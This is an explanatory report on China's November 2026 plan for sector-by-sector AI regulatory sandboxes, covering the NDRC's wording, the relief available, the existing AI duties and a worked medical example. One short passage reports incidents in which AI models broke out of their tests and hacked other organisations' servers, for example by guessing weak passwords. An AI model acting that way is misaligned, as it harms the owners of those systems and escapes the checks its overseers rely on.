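# China's plan for sector-specific AI regulatory sandboxes, announced in November 2026

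## What a regulatory sandbox is and who regulates AI in China

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, with guidance or some relief from the normal rules. A firm can offer a small number of customers something that existing rules forbid or do not yet cover. The regulator observes the results, then decides how to treat the product in general. Britain's financial regulator is usually credited with the first formal sandbox, and 吕, 陈 and colleagues (2026), in *静态到敏捷*, trace how the idea spread from financial technology to artificial intelligence. They compared the procedures of nine countries and found that the design of AI sandboxes was still exploratory and that governments differed even on basic matters such as legal authority. In November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced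 that China would introduce AI sandboxes sector by sector.

There is no agreed definition of a regulatory sandbox, as Quan notes in *A Few Thoughts on Regulatory Sandboxes*. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority described it as a "safe space" in which businesses can test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Chinese officials put more emphasis on containment. The market regulator of the south-western city of Chongqing (重庆市市场监督管理局), in its 2024 instructions to local offices, *关于开展“沙盒监管”工作的指导意见*, describes drawing a boundary around certain firms, treating them leniently inside it, forgiving and correcting mistakes within controllable limits, and keeping any trouble from spreading outside.

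This wording reflects an older Chinese policy idea, "inclusive and prudent" supervision (包容审慎监管). 刘 (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, explains it as giving new kinds of business time to develop and room for trial and error, and intervening only when, and as far as, the risk to the public warrants. A national regulation on the business environment has required government departments to supervise new technologies and industries this way since January 2020. 刘 also notes that such flexible supervision can leave people uncertain about how officials will act. The article recommends formal experiments, among other remedies, and a sandbox is one way to run them.

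### Entry, trial, relief and exit

Suppose a firm has written software that does the work of a letting agent. It answers tenants' questions, negotiates the rent within limits the landlord sets, and draws up the lease. Suppose the city also requires a licensed human agent to sign every lease. The firm can hire agents to sign, which would cancel most of the savings from the software, or it can ask the housing regulator for a place in a sandbox.

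To enter a sandbox, the firm submits an application that identifies the rule standing in its way, gives evidence that the software works, and sets out what the firm will do for a tenant who ends up with a bad lease. Officials then accept or refuse it. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial district of the capital, has run a real procedure like this, called "sandbox approval", since June 2026. It is open to products and business models that depart from current rules or that no rule yet covers (华, *北京经开区“沙盒审批”助力新兴产业合规发展*, 2026). Officials there consider the applicant's credit record, the novelty of the project, the ownership of the intellectual property, the stability of the technology and the firm's ability to control risks (北京日报, *为虚拟偶像核发全国首张“数字艺人卡” 新质生产力“沙盒审批”率先在北京亦庄落地*, 2026). Industry specialists help decide.

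In the supervised trial, the letting software might handle 200 leases in one district over six months. A licensed agent would read a sample every week, and the firm would pass each complaint on to the regulator. 北京青年报's *北京经开区率先在机器人、数字人营业性演出领域启动试点 数字艺人获颁“沙盒审批”证明* (2026) defines a sandbox by similar limits, with a fixed scope, period and number of users. In the Beijing district, a firm must also write a trial plan that passes a review before the trial starts. Officials check for risks at set points during the trial, and order the firm to stop if they find a serious hazard or if the trial cannot deliver the expected results.

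Relief from the rules lasts as long as the trial and is usually the firm's reason for applying. In the letting software's trial, the 200 leases need no agent's signature. *生成式AI监管沙盒的构建* (罗 and 洪, 2026) proposes a sandbox design for generative AI that sets exemptions by time, application scenario and type of user. The letting software's exemption could last six months, cover flats but not shops, and apply only to tenants who have agreed to deal with a machine.

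When the firm leaves the sandbox, it may get a licence to carry on if the leases were sound. The regulator may instead return it to the normal rules, including the signature rule, or stop the product. 罗 and 洪 distinguish five possible decisions at this point. They also propose that the firm deal properly with the data and personal information it holds and write an exit report jointly with the regulator. Any case for changing the signature rule for everybody would have to draw on evidence like that in the report.

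In the Beijing district, a firm can apply for its exit review only after it has finished the trial tasks, reached the expected results, and had no safety accidents or compliance disputes. Several departments then check the record together and issue the ordinary licence. These conditions are strict for a scheme whose stated purpose is to allow room for error, and they may give firms a reason not to report small problems.

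The sandbox also affects firms outside it. The letting firm no longer pays agents to sign its leases, but its rivals still do. Knight and Mitchell warn about this kind of privilege in *The Sandbox Paradox*, which argues that looser rules for a few financial technology companies can be unfair to their competitors.

### Three kinds of relief

Advice on existing rules is the mildest form of relief. The letting firm asks whether an agent may approve leases in batches or must open each one, and the regulator answers without changing any rule. Such advice is useful where the law is vague, as it is for trade in data. In *“沙盒”破题，法治赋能新质生产力* (王 and 姜, 2026), an official in Binjiang, a district of the eastern city of Hangzhou, explains that current law sets principles for using data and protecting privacy but does not make clear how to register rights in data or how to trade it. Zhao Hanqing, whose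 company entered the Beijing sandbox with a virtual pop idol, told 北京日报 that companies most fear not knowing where the rules are.

A sandbox can go further and protect firms from penalties. The rule stays in force, but a firm that breaks it during the trial is not fined. If the letting software files a lease with the housing office two days late, the regulator only tells the firm to fix the fault. Binjiang treats the whole district as a sandbox for data products and, as 王 and 姜 report, waives penalties for minor violations and for first violations. This helps a firm that occasionally breaks a rule, but it does little for a product that breaks one every time it runs. The letting software would use up its first-violation protection on the first unsigned lease.

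Suspending a rule solves that problem. The rule does not apply to named participants for a set time, so they cannot break it and do not need to be forgiven. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, describes a sandbox this way, as a chance to "challenge existing regulations for up to a year", with limited risk and with lessons for everybody if the idea turns out badly. Suspension is also the hardest kind to grant, because somebody must have the legal power to suspend the rule.

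A tenant who loses money through a faulty lease may still sue the firm, whichever kind of relief it has, because being spared a fine by the state doesn't settle whether the firm owes compensation. In *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示*, 张 (2024) describes the lack of grounds for reducing participants' liability for harm as a gap in the European Union's AI sandboxes. The article also urged China to set the goals of its sandboxes industry by industry, two years before the NDRC announced sandboxes by sector.

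### Regulatory and technical sandboxes

The word "sandbox" comes from computing, where it means an isolated environment in which a program can run without reaching outside systems. Engineers use it to test software they do not yet trust. 王 and 姜 start from this meaning and present the Binjiang scheme as borrowing from it. Chinese writers use the same word, 沙盒, for both technical and regulatory sandboxes.

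A regulatory sandbox works in nearly the opposite way to a technical one. Before it applied to the regulator, the letting firm might have run its software on a sealed machine with made-up tenants, where a mistake could hurt nobody. That is a technical sandbox, which needs no official's permission and fails if the software gets out. In the regulatory sandbox, the same software writes to real people and binds them to real leases. The law limits the district, the period and the number of tenants, but these limits hold only as long as the firm keeps to them and the regulator checks. The sandbox can fail even if the firm keeps to every limit, because 200 tenants could still sign bad leases.

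Official language blurs the difference between an isolated test environment and a trial with customers. 北京青年报 describes an isolated test area from which risks do not spread, which is true of a sealed computer but only loosely true of a trial with customers. Caps on time and users limit how many people a product can harm, but it can still harm those who take part. A regulator can require both kinds of testing, making a firm test its software in isolation before the public uses it.

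### Trigger-based supervision

Chinese policy documents often pair sandboxes with trigger-based supervision (触发式监管), in which regulators step in only when a set condition is met, such as a complaint or a risk threshold. The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's national plan for 2026 to 2030, commits to exploring both. *“沙盒监管”、触发式监管* (王, 2026), an explainer in the state magazine Banyuetan, presents them as answers to the long-standing problem of how to control a new industry without stifling it or letting it grow unchecked.

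*技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究* (黄 and 覃, 2026), by two scholars at the Communist Party's school in Beijing, gives the fullest account of how sandboxes and trigger-based supervision might work together. It uses electric cars as its case and sorts technologies by maturity. Sandboxes suit technologies whose risks are still unknown, such as advanced automated driving and solid-state batteries. A firm tests a limited number of vehicles in a limited area for a limited time while officials collect data and write the standards. Trigger-based supervision suits mature, widespread technology. Regulators set thresholds for accident rates, complaint rates, product defects and intellectual property infringements, and monitor these through vehicle data. They leave a firm alone unless it crosses a threshold, then escalate from a warning to an order to fix the problem, and finally to a recall or a penalty.

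Under this scheme, the letting software would move from one regime to the other once it was licensed. The regulator would stop reading samples and would step in again only if, say, more than one lease in a hundred drew a complaint. This works if complaints arrive quickly and someone counts them honestly, but it works badly for rare, severe harm because there may be no sign of trouble before the harm occurs. 黄 and 覃 offer a design without trial results, and they acknowledge that further testing is needed to see whether it suits other industries, including AI.

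Local practice has been more modest. In 宜昌市市场监督管理局's *关于在新兴产业领域推行触发式监管的意见* (2022), the market regulator of Yichang, in central China, offered trigger-based supervision to low-risk firms in seven emerging industries. The policy covered routine checks on matters such as company registration, annual reports and trademark use. It excluded anything that affected personal safety, property or public safety. Reducing paperwork inspections helps firms, but it is a much smaller change than supervising a risky product by its accident rate.

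### The agencies and the missing law

Several bodies share responsibility for AI in China. The NDRC draws up the five-year plans and coordinates economic policy, and it has visibly helped push for an AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and handles filings from providers of generative AI services. It is an active enforcer. *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所, lists a clean-up campaign in which the agency had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products.

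The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and oversees much of its manufacturing side. In October 2026, it put the number of Chinese AI companies at more than 6,600, according to a headline linked in 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology makes research policy, including rules on research ethics. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition, product quality and consumer protection. In February 2026, it published five cases of unfair competition in AI, according to that month's digest from 植德律师事务所. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, passes the laws and approves the five-year plans. Many of the rules an AI firm might want relief from therefore belong to agencies other than the one that announced the sandboxes.

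财新网 reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had no dedicated national AI law for these agencies to apply, although the justice minister, He Rong, had promised in the spring to speed up research on one.

China has a series of narrower rules, and *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) gives the standard sympathetic account of their origins. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI, describes regulators who wait for a technology to cause visible social concern and then write a rule for it. They began with recommendation algorithms in 2022, moved on to synthetic media and generative AI, and by 2026 had reached chatbots that act like human companions. Each rule builds on the last and mainly addresses how people use a technology. Zhang calls this a "small, fast and targeted approach" and regards it as a step toward a fuller legal framework.

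The sequence of rules mostly supports this account. Generative AI fits it least well, since Zhang concedes that its risks can arise unpredictably in many settings at once, and a regulator who waits for a concrete problem may wait too long. Writing rules one problem at a time also leaves a new product subject to several rules or to none. In *全球人工智能治理的立法观察*, a comparison of AI legislation around the world, 孙 and 玉苏甫 (2026) write that the law is falling behind the technology everywhere and suggest that legislators use sandboxes to help the law keep up.

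## What the NDRC announced on 3 November 2026

The NDRC announced the sandbox plan at a press conference on the morning of 3 November, though it was a small part of the event. The press conference was the first in a series called "Forging ahead in the 15th Five-Year Plan period" (奋进“十五五”), and its subject was "fostering and strengthening new growth drivers" (培育壮大新动能). The NDRC's notice lists nine topics on which officials answered questions, including three about AI: the "AI Plus" campaign to spread the technology through the economy, the orderly development of AI, and international cooperation.

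Wang Ruomeng (王若蒙), who spoke on AI, is a deputy head of the NDRC's Department of Innovation and High-Tech Development. An official at that level can describe what the commission intends but cannot commit the ministries that enforce most AI rules. The briefing was mainly about growth. Ren Zhongbao, another deputy head of the department, predicted that China's emerging pillar industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030, up from nearly 6 trillion in 2025, China National Radio reported.

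### The wording on sandboxes

Chinese media published two versions of what Wang said about sandboxes. One is in *国家发展改革委新闻发布会聚焦培育壮大新动能* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The other is in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article on the news portal ifeng that also quotes the earlier line from the Five-Year Plan outline.

| Where the wording appears | Chinese | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Five-Year Plan outline, as quoted by ifeng | 探索“沙盒监管”、触发式监管等新型监管方式 | explore new methods of supervision such as "sandbox supervision" and trigger-based supervision |
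| Wang, as reported by Xinhua | 支持建设面向不同领域的人工智能“监管沙盒” | support the building of AI "regulatory sandboxes" for different fields |
| Wang, as reported by ifeng | 推出分行业的监管沙盒 | launch regulatory sandboxes by industry |

The verbs imply different levels of commitment. A government that says it will "explore" an idea can study it and then drop it. "Support the building of" is a stronger commitment but doesn't specify who will build, so the NDRC could meet it by encouraging a ministry or a city to set up its own sandbox. Only "launch" commits the government to opening one.

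Xinhua's version is probably closer to what Wang said. The ifeng article attributes its headline to American media and cites Bloomberg, and its quotations look like Chinese that was translated into English and back. China National Radio and the financial outlet 财闻 both quote Wang as saying that AI safety is not a problem any one company, industry or country can "solve alone" (独自解决). ifeng's quotation uses "deal with" (应对) instead, has a different word for "company", and words the closing call for international cooperation differently. "Launch" may likewise be a translator's choice. But Xinhua also paraphrased the sandbox clause, and its reporters could have shortened it, so only the NDRC's transcript can show which verb Wang used.

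The two versions also differ slightly on how China would divide the sandboxes. The ifeng article uses 行业, which means an industry. Xinhua uses 领域, a looser word that could cover an industry, such as health care, or an area that cuts across industries, such as the use of personal data. "By sector" is a fair translation of both, but Wang may not have had a list of industries in mind.

### The other commitments on AI

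Wang's main legal commitment was to speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law (基础性综合性立法). 财新网 reported that the law would draw on China's experience of governing AI and form the "four beams and eight pillars", or main supports, of the legal system for AI. Wang also promised faster work on narrower legislation to secure shared inputs such as data, computing power and algorithms, and to regulate important uses. The comprehensive law would therefore sit alongside more specific rules. According to ifeng, officials would also review the rules regularly and revise outdated provisions.

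The second large commitment was to life-cycle safety standards, which cover an AI system from its data and training to its deployment and operation. Wang paired them with ethical norms for the same stages. Wang did not name the standards or say whether they would be compulsory.

The most practical promises for companies, and the obligations attached to them, appear only in ifeng's article, not in the reports by Xinhua, China National Radio or 财新网. According to ifeng, Wang said the government would ease compliance through supporting guidance and transition periods, during which firms need not yet comply in full with a new rule. In return, developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Wang may well have made these points, since news reports of a long briefing are selective, but the terms are uncertain.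 For example, ifeng does not specify whether companies would disclose incidents to a regulator or to the public, or how quickly.

Xinhua reports a promise of better coordination between government departments, including mutual recognition of the results of supervision (监管结果互认). Wang's phrase is general and could equally refer to inspections or safety tests, but if it applies to sandboxes, a trial in one city would count in another. Firms have a reason to want this. An August 2026 commentary on 中金在线, a financial website, complained that admission to a sandbox in one place did not give access to the rest of the country, and called this an obstacle to the movement of AI resources between regions.

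The plans for AI Plus were more concrete. Yicai, a financial news outlet, reported that Wang wanted to begin with dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious and difficult work, such as mining, work at height and disaster relief. The government would continue to build national test bases for AI applications in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine. These bases pool computing power, models and data so that companies in an industry can solve common problems, and help write standards. Wang promised detailed plans for key industries and a guide that classifies uses of AI.

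Wang also addressed the effects of AI on ordinary people. On jobs, Wang promised closer monitoring of workers at risk of replacement, changes to social insurance to match new ways of working, and official recognition of occupations such as model trainer and data annotator. On rights, Wang said the government would improve its ability to trace misuse of AI and would punish crimes committed with it, with special protection for children and the elderly. Wang mentioned algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and leaks of private information as public concerns. On mental health, Wang promised to set clearer boundaries between people and machines and to step in against addiction and emotional dependence.

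### Wang's reasons

According to 财闻, Wang justified the emphasis on safety by saying that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026. Wang also said that a large model developed in China had recently helped respond to an international safety incident, with fairly good results. 财闻's account doesn't identify the incidents or the model, so the claim about the model is hard to check.

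The ifeng article gives two examples of its own. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then found three cases in more than 141,000 evaluations where its Claude models had hacked into other organisations' systems, using methods such as guessing weak passwords.

Wang concluded from the incidents that countries had to cooperate. Wang called for joint work on safety standards within a multilateral framework, and for governments to coordinate when they report vulnerabilities, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. China is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xinhua reported had 38 founding member states. The Chinese and American presidents agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ifeng.

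The incidents support disclosure and safety standards that cover testing, but they do little to justify regulatory sandboxes, where products reach real users. According to ifeng, Wang's reason for the sandboxes was to give companies more room to innovate by trial and error. The August commentary in 中金在线 conflated technical and regulatory sandboxes. It began with models that had escaped their tests and broken into real companies' systems, then turned to weaknesses in China's regulatory sandboxes, although a better regulatory sandbox would not have kept those models inside a technical one.

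### From the Five-Year Plan to November

The Five-Year Plan outline had already mentioned sandboxes, but the phrase ifeng quotes does not name AI or any other industry. Yicai reported in June 2026 that the outline separately commits the government to strengthening AI governance through better laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical norms. The government's annual work report had also called for better AI governance, for the first time.

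Over the spring, officials worked mostly on ethics. In March, ten government departments issued trial measures for the ethical review of AI, and in May the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began a programme to try them out in selected provinces. On 19 May, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published guidelines on ethics and safety in AI applications. Three days later, NDRC spokesman Li Chao said that work on AI legislation was at the research stage.

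In June, exploring sandbox supervision for AI was an expert's recommendation, not an NDRC commitment. It came from an article by Yu Xiaohui, who runs the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute. Yu argued that sandboxes and trigger-based supervision would lower the cost of regulation and let young AI technologies make mistakes and correct them, which is close to the reason Wang gave in November. Yicai's report puts the line about sandbox supervision directly under its headline, which makes it look like part of the government's announcements on 17 June. That day, the government published a white paper on global governance, and Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the NDRC, spoke at the launch about China's international work on AI.

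In Shanghai on 7 July, Wang set out the NDRC's agenda for the AI industry. It had five parts: faster innovation, wider use, closer cooperation within the industry, openness to other countries, and safety. According to 每日经济新闻, a business newspaper, the safety part included faster legislation and protection against deepfakes, data misuse and leaks of private information. The newspaper's summary of the five parts did not mention sandboxes.

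证券时报 reported that another NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised on 31 July to speed up the passage of an "AI law". Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. The technology site IT之家 added that he wanted systems for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Neither outlet mentioned sandboxes.

Unlike these statements, Wang's November remarks applied the sandbox idea specifically to AI and envisaged separate sandboxes for different fields. The life-cycle standards, transition periods and mutual recognition of supervision results also went beyond the agenda Wang had presented in July. The promise of faster legislation was much less new, since the justice minister had promised something similar in March and the NDRC had done so twice in July. The phrase "basic and comprehensive" made it clearer what kind of law the government wanted, but Wang set no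 date for a draft.

### What Wang left open

A company could not apply for anything based on the announcement. The firm with the letting software, for instance, would not know whether housing was one of the fields. The four industries with test bases are plausible first candidates, but Wang named them as part of AI Plus. A test base gives a company computing power and data, not permission to depart from a rule.

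Wang also did not name a lead regulator. The phrase "support the building of" could mean that the housing ministry runs a sandbox for rental software, or that a city runs it with the NDRC's encouragement. Wang did not specify an entry test, a limit on the number of users or a maximum length for trials.

The form of relief is also unknown. "Room for trial and error" could mean anything from giving advice to suspending a rule, and Wang identified no legal basis for suspension. The sandboxes could be years away if they have to wait for the comprehensive law. A ministry could open one much sooner if existing powers allow it, though probably with milder relief. The only timetable in Xinhua's report is the plan period, which runs to the end of 2030.

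No implementing document appears to have followed by early December 2026. The NDRC held four more press conferences in the series. 人民日报's *这5场发布会，传递了哪些信号* (2026), published on 14 November, summarised all five and said that every sentence of the Five-Year Plan outline was becoming specialised plans, implementation schemes and lists of projects. Its examples included integrated circuits, nursing beds and childcare places, but not sandboxes.

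On 24 November, the market regulator announced a separate pilot for AI standards in five free trade zones (北京日报, *我国在5个自贸试验区开展人工智能标准化自主开放试点*, 2026). The background is that Chinese AI companies face different rules abroad. The pilot could eventually help with the standards Wang promised, but a standards pilot does not by itself exempt a company from any rule.

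## How the sandboxes would work alongside the safety rules

A firm in one of the new sandboxes would still have to follow China's ordinary AI rules, except any that the regulator agreed to change. China has no single AI act, and the law firm HSF Kramer describes a framework of national plans, regulations on particular uses of AI, technical standards, and older laws on subjects such as cybersecurity and personal data.

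### The duties in late 2026

| Duty | Main rule | Date | What a firm must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Provisional measures on generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Assess the service and file it with the cyberspace regulator before launch |
| Content labelling | Measures for labelling AI-generated content | In force since 1 September 2025 | Mark AI-made content visibly and in the file's metadata |
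| Ethics review | Trial measures on AI ethics review | Issued in March 2026 | Submit research that carries ethical risks to a review committee |
| Care for users of human-like AI | Provisional measures on human-like interactive services | Draft in December 2025, final version by early May 2026 | In the draft: secure users' data, limit emotional dependence and protect children |
| Network security | Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 | Protect networks and manage security risks |
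| Incident reporting | National measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | In force since 1 November 2025 | Report a serious incident, in most cases within four hours |
| Vulnerability reporting | Provisions on security vulnerabilities in network products | In force since 1 September 2021 | Report a flaw in a product to the industry ministry within two days |

Filing has the most effect on when a product can launch. The generative AI measures require it for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. Nearly 800 models had completed filing, according to Yao Xu, a governance researcher interviewed in Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train and test a model without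 coming under them.

The labelling measures give duties to more parties. According to HSF Kramer, the company that generates a picture or a voice must label it, the platform that carries it must check the label, and the app store must ask developers whether their apps generate content. Users must declare AI-made material when they post it. Since February 2026, a separate rule for shopping broadcasts has required sellers to keep telling viewers that a presenter is artificial for as long as it is on screen.

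Ethics review starts earlier, during research. General measures from 2023 already required a second review by outside experts for certain systems, including highly autonomous ones that make decisions where people's health or safety is at stake. The March 2026 measures deal specifically with AI, and officials are still working out how to apply them. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that in August vice industry minister Xin Guobin said the government was still organising reviews in several cities.

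The amended Cybersecurity Law's new provisions on AI mostly commit the state to tasks such as supporting basic research, improving ethical standards and strengthening safety oversight. Companies' duties still come mainly from the law's older requirements and from two 2021 laws, on data security and personal information. The personal information law limits a company to the minimum data it needs for a clear purpose.

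Both reporting rules deal with networks and software. One covers cybersecurity incidents, such as a leak of a hospital's patient records, and the other covers vulnerabilities, such as a login page that accepts any password. If a model's output advises a patient to take twice the right dose, the error may fall under neither rule, because nobody broke in and the code ran as its programmers intended. The disclosure duty that Wang announced in November could close this gap if regulators define an AI incident by the harm it does.

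Planned rules for finance suggest how strict one sector's reporting requirements could become. The rules, which 财新网 reported on in July 2026, would grade cyber incidents at financial institutions by severity. For an incident of the third grade or above, institutions would have to hold people to account for poor management and for concealing the incident, giving a false account of it or deliberately reporting it late.

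Standards supply much of the technical detail. The market regulator counted 30 national AI standards in September 2025, with 84 more in preparation. The industry ministry counted nearly 200 "key" standards in August 2026, presumably on a broader definition. Some already apply to separate stages of a system's life, such as labelling training data, securing a finished service and responding to an emergency. Wang's life-cycle standards would have to connect these and fill the gaps. The main national standards for generative AI are recommendations, so a firm doesn't break the law simply by not following one, although officials can refer to them when they examine a filing.

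### Whether a comprehensive law can keep pace

Members of the National People's Congress proposed a comprehensive AI law in June 2025, well before Wang promised one. Their proposal would sort AI systems by risk, provide for ethical assessment and clarify companies' obligations throughout a system's life cycle. Much of what Wang described in November had therefore already been proposed.

Supporters of faster legislation argue that the technology has developed faster than the law. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made this case in an article summarised in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He wanted specific laws on AI research, development, application and oversight, and a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. In the week of the NDRC's announcement, experts at a cyberspace forum in Wuzhen also called for stronger legal frameworks, according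 to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026).

Yao agrees that AI is moving quickly but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In Yao's view, the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to become visible, and legislators who understand a problem by then can pass a strong law with little resistance. AI changes too fast for this approach, and a hurried law may be out of date when it takes effect and achieve little.

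Yao's main evidence is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Many countries began to borrow from it in 2016 and then took three or four years to revise their own laws. Yao argues that by the time those laws took effect, Europe had started to acknowledge the GDPR's faults, and the countries that had copied it had little room to adjust. Yao sees the EU's AI Act as another warning, but thinks its grading of systems by risk is worth trying. Yao would rather China make quick, small changes to its existing rules than pass one "super-law".

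This argument applies most strongly to a long, detailed law. A short law that set principles and assigned responsibilities would become outdated more slowly, and Wang's phrase "basic and comprehensive" could describe such a law. Small rules also become outdated. Nearly three years after the generative AI measures appeared, Yao said only that it was worth discussing whether to reform the filing system.

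How often officials revise the rules may matter more than how many subjects each rule covers. The regular reviews that ifeng reported have no stated interval. Sandboxes could help with these reviews by giving officials evidence they otherwise lack about what happened to a few hundred people when a rule did not apply.

### Transition periods, guidance and sandboxes

Wang offered companies transition periods, guidance and sandboxes, all of which make rules less burdensome. Suppose a new standard requires every AI service to store its conversations with users for a year. A transition period would give every company until, say, next January to build the storage. In guidance, the regulator would explain whether a phone call counts as a conversation and whether a written summary is enough. In a sandbox, ten named companies could store conversations for only a month while the regulator checks whether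 it can still resolve their customers' complaints.

A transition period suits a company that knows how to comply but needs time. It treats competitors equally and requires almost nothing from the regulator. But users go without the new protection until the deadline, and the regulator learns little about whether the rule is a good one. It also doesn't help a company whose product breaks the rule by design, since the product will still be illegal after the deadline.

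China's AI rules already come with transition periods, most of them short. Regulators issued the labelling measures in March 2025, about six months before they took effect in September. Companies had about a month to prepare for the generative AI measures. The legislature approved the cybersecurity amendments in October 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. Wang's promise would add something only if the periods became longer or if regulators based them on how much work each rule creates.

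Guidance helps when a rule is vague. Yao argues that regulation can encourage innovation by making the limits clear, which reduces uncertainty for companies. The national committee for cybersecurity standards has published separate guides on how to put the hidden AI label into text, image, audio and video files, which is the kind of detail engineers need. But guidance can also be unwelcome, because a company that has interpreted a vague rule leniently may learn that it has to do more.

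Only the sandbox changes the duty itself, and only for the companies admitted to it. A sandbox makes most sense when the regulator doubts that a rule suits a new product and wants to find out. A commentary in 北京青年报 on the Beijing district's scheme describes a move from "standards first" to approval that develops alongside the industry. That approach is attractive where no sensible standard exists yet, but a company seeking an exemption from an existing sensible standard should need a better reason than the cost of complying.

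### A medical assistant, duty by duty

Suppose a company has built an AI assistant for hospital outpatients. Patients describe their symptoms in an app, and the assistant asks questions, reads any scans and suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. The company now wants the assistant to renew prescriptions for people with stable high blood pressure without waiting for the doctor, so it applies for a nine-month trial with 500 patients at two hospitals. The assistant could renew only the same drug at the same dose, and a doctor would check each renewal within a day.

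The NDRC has not published terms for a medical sandbox, so the treatment of each duty described here is inferred from the purpose of the rules and from the scheme in Beijing.

A sandbox could most plausibly relax the rule that blocks the product. China's 2022 rules on online medical care forbid AI software to replace a doctor or generate prescriptions automatically. The sandbox could allow the doctor to check prescriptions afterwards. Guidance would not help, because the ban is clear, and a transition period would only postpone the problem. The limits on drug, dose and number of patients make this a fairly modest experiment, but a mistake could still hurt a patient, for instance one whose kidneys have started to fail since the last blood test.

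The scans are a harder case because software that reads them to help doctors make decisions counts as a medical device, which the company must register before selling. A regulator would have little reason to waive registration for 500 patients when a missed tumour could kill any one of them. But it might agree in advance to a list of small software updates that the company could make during the trial without new approval for each one.

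Only the timing of filing might change, with the cyberspace regulator letting the trial begin while it examined the model. The security assessment is largely about public opinion, and a trial involving blood pressure tablets and 500 invited patients would have little effect on that. The cyberspace regulator would have to agree to this itself, since a health regulator does not run the filing system.

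Labelling should stay, because it costs the company almost nothing and patients need to know that a machine renewed their prescription. The protections for personal information should also stay, including the requirement for separate consent to use health data. A trial gives the company a reason to collect more data than usual, so patients need these protections at least as much as before. The duties to report cyber incidents and vulnerabilities should stay too.

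Ethics review would also remain, since an autonomous system that handles people's medicine is close to the kind that the 2023 measures require outside experts to review. The company could reasonably ask for one review that both hospitals accept, which would save time without removing any protection.

The company may need guidance on the measures for human-like AI more than an exemption from them. The assistant greets patients every morning and asks whether they have taken their tablets. If it does so in a warm, personal voice, it might come under the measures, whose draft required companies to limit emotional dependence. But a medical reminder is supposed to become a habit. A short explanation of how to tell a useful routine from emotional dependence would probably be enough.

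Other duties could become stricter. 华 reported that robots and virtual performers in the Beijing district must pass a content safety review before appearing in a commercial show, and that a dedicated safety officer must be present. Companies must also retain data and report to officials in real time. According to 北京青年报, the monitoring system combines automatic warnings with a quick human response. Officials would be unlikely to require less of software that renews heart medicine.

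The medical trial might therefore need a doctor on call at all hours, a complete record of the assistant's decisions, and a report whenever the checking doctor reversed a renewal. The reports would be the most useful, because they would reveal errors before they hurt anyone, and the ordinary incident rules would not cover such near misses. An exit test as strict as Beijing's could discourage these reports if officials counted near misses as accidents.

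Under these terms, the company would get one large concession in exchange for closer supervision than its competitors face. This is worthwhile if the ban on automatic prescriptions is keeping its product off the market, but a company whose only problem is slow filing would do better to stay out of the sandbox.

### Relief from rules or a test before release

The medical company applies voluntarily, but a regulator could also make sandboxes compulsory to stop companies from releasing risky products too early. Christopher Pissarides, an economist at the London School of Economics who won a Nobel prize in 2010, proposed this at a forum in Beijing in March 2026. According to the China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026), he argued that high-risk AI applications should have to pass stress tests and pilot trials in controlled environments before regulators approve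 their release. A group of technical, social and economic experts would assess new types of application, and low-risk ones would skip the sandbox.

Pissarides presented this as a lesson from financial technology, but the sandboxes there are mostly voluntary. Companies join a voluntary sandbox when a rule is holding them back, and their products aren't necessarily the riskiest. The maker of a dangerous product that breaks no existing rule would have no reason to join. Pissarides's compulsory version would include that product if the experts recognised the danger when they sorted the applications.

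The compulsory scheme would also need far more capacity. Suppose the health regulator can supervise ten trials a year and 60 companies want to launch. The other 50 could carry on under the normal rules if the scheme were voluntary, but under the compulsory one they would have to wait, so a shortage of officials would delay products that may be safe. The expert group could shorten the queue by exempting more applications, but each exemption would weaken the test as a safeguard. Pissarides warned that rules that stifle innovation defeat their own purpose.

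Chatbots in China must already go through filing before release, and the scan-reading software must go through registration. Another test would add little for these products unless it examined something different, such as how patients behave once they trust the assistant. Officials have also considered a purely technical sandbox. The December 2025 draft on human-like services encouraged companies to connect to a "sandbox" platform for testing the safety of their products, but joining it would not have excused them from any rule.

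Wang's promise of more room for trial and error fits voluntary relief much better than a compulsory test. A single trial could still serve as both. The 500-patient trial would give the company relief from the prescription ban, and the results would help the regulator decide whether to allow the product at all. But the regulator would be helping the company make the trial work while also judging whether it had worked, and the company would be under pressure to show good results when it most needed to be open about bad ones.

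### General-purpose models

Sector sandboxes suit products that do one job in one industry, but companies build many such products on the same general-purpose model. The medical assistant, a program that drafts leases and a homework tutor could all share a model. If that model tends to invent facts when a user sounds impatient, all three products will have the fault. The health regulator would see only the wrong medical advice, and might conclude that the assistant needed better instructions. The trial would also test one version of the model, and the developer could replace that version halfway through.

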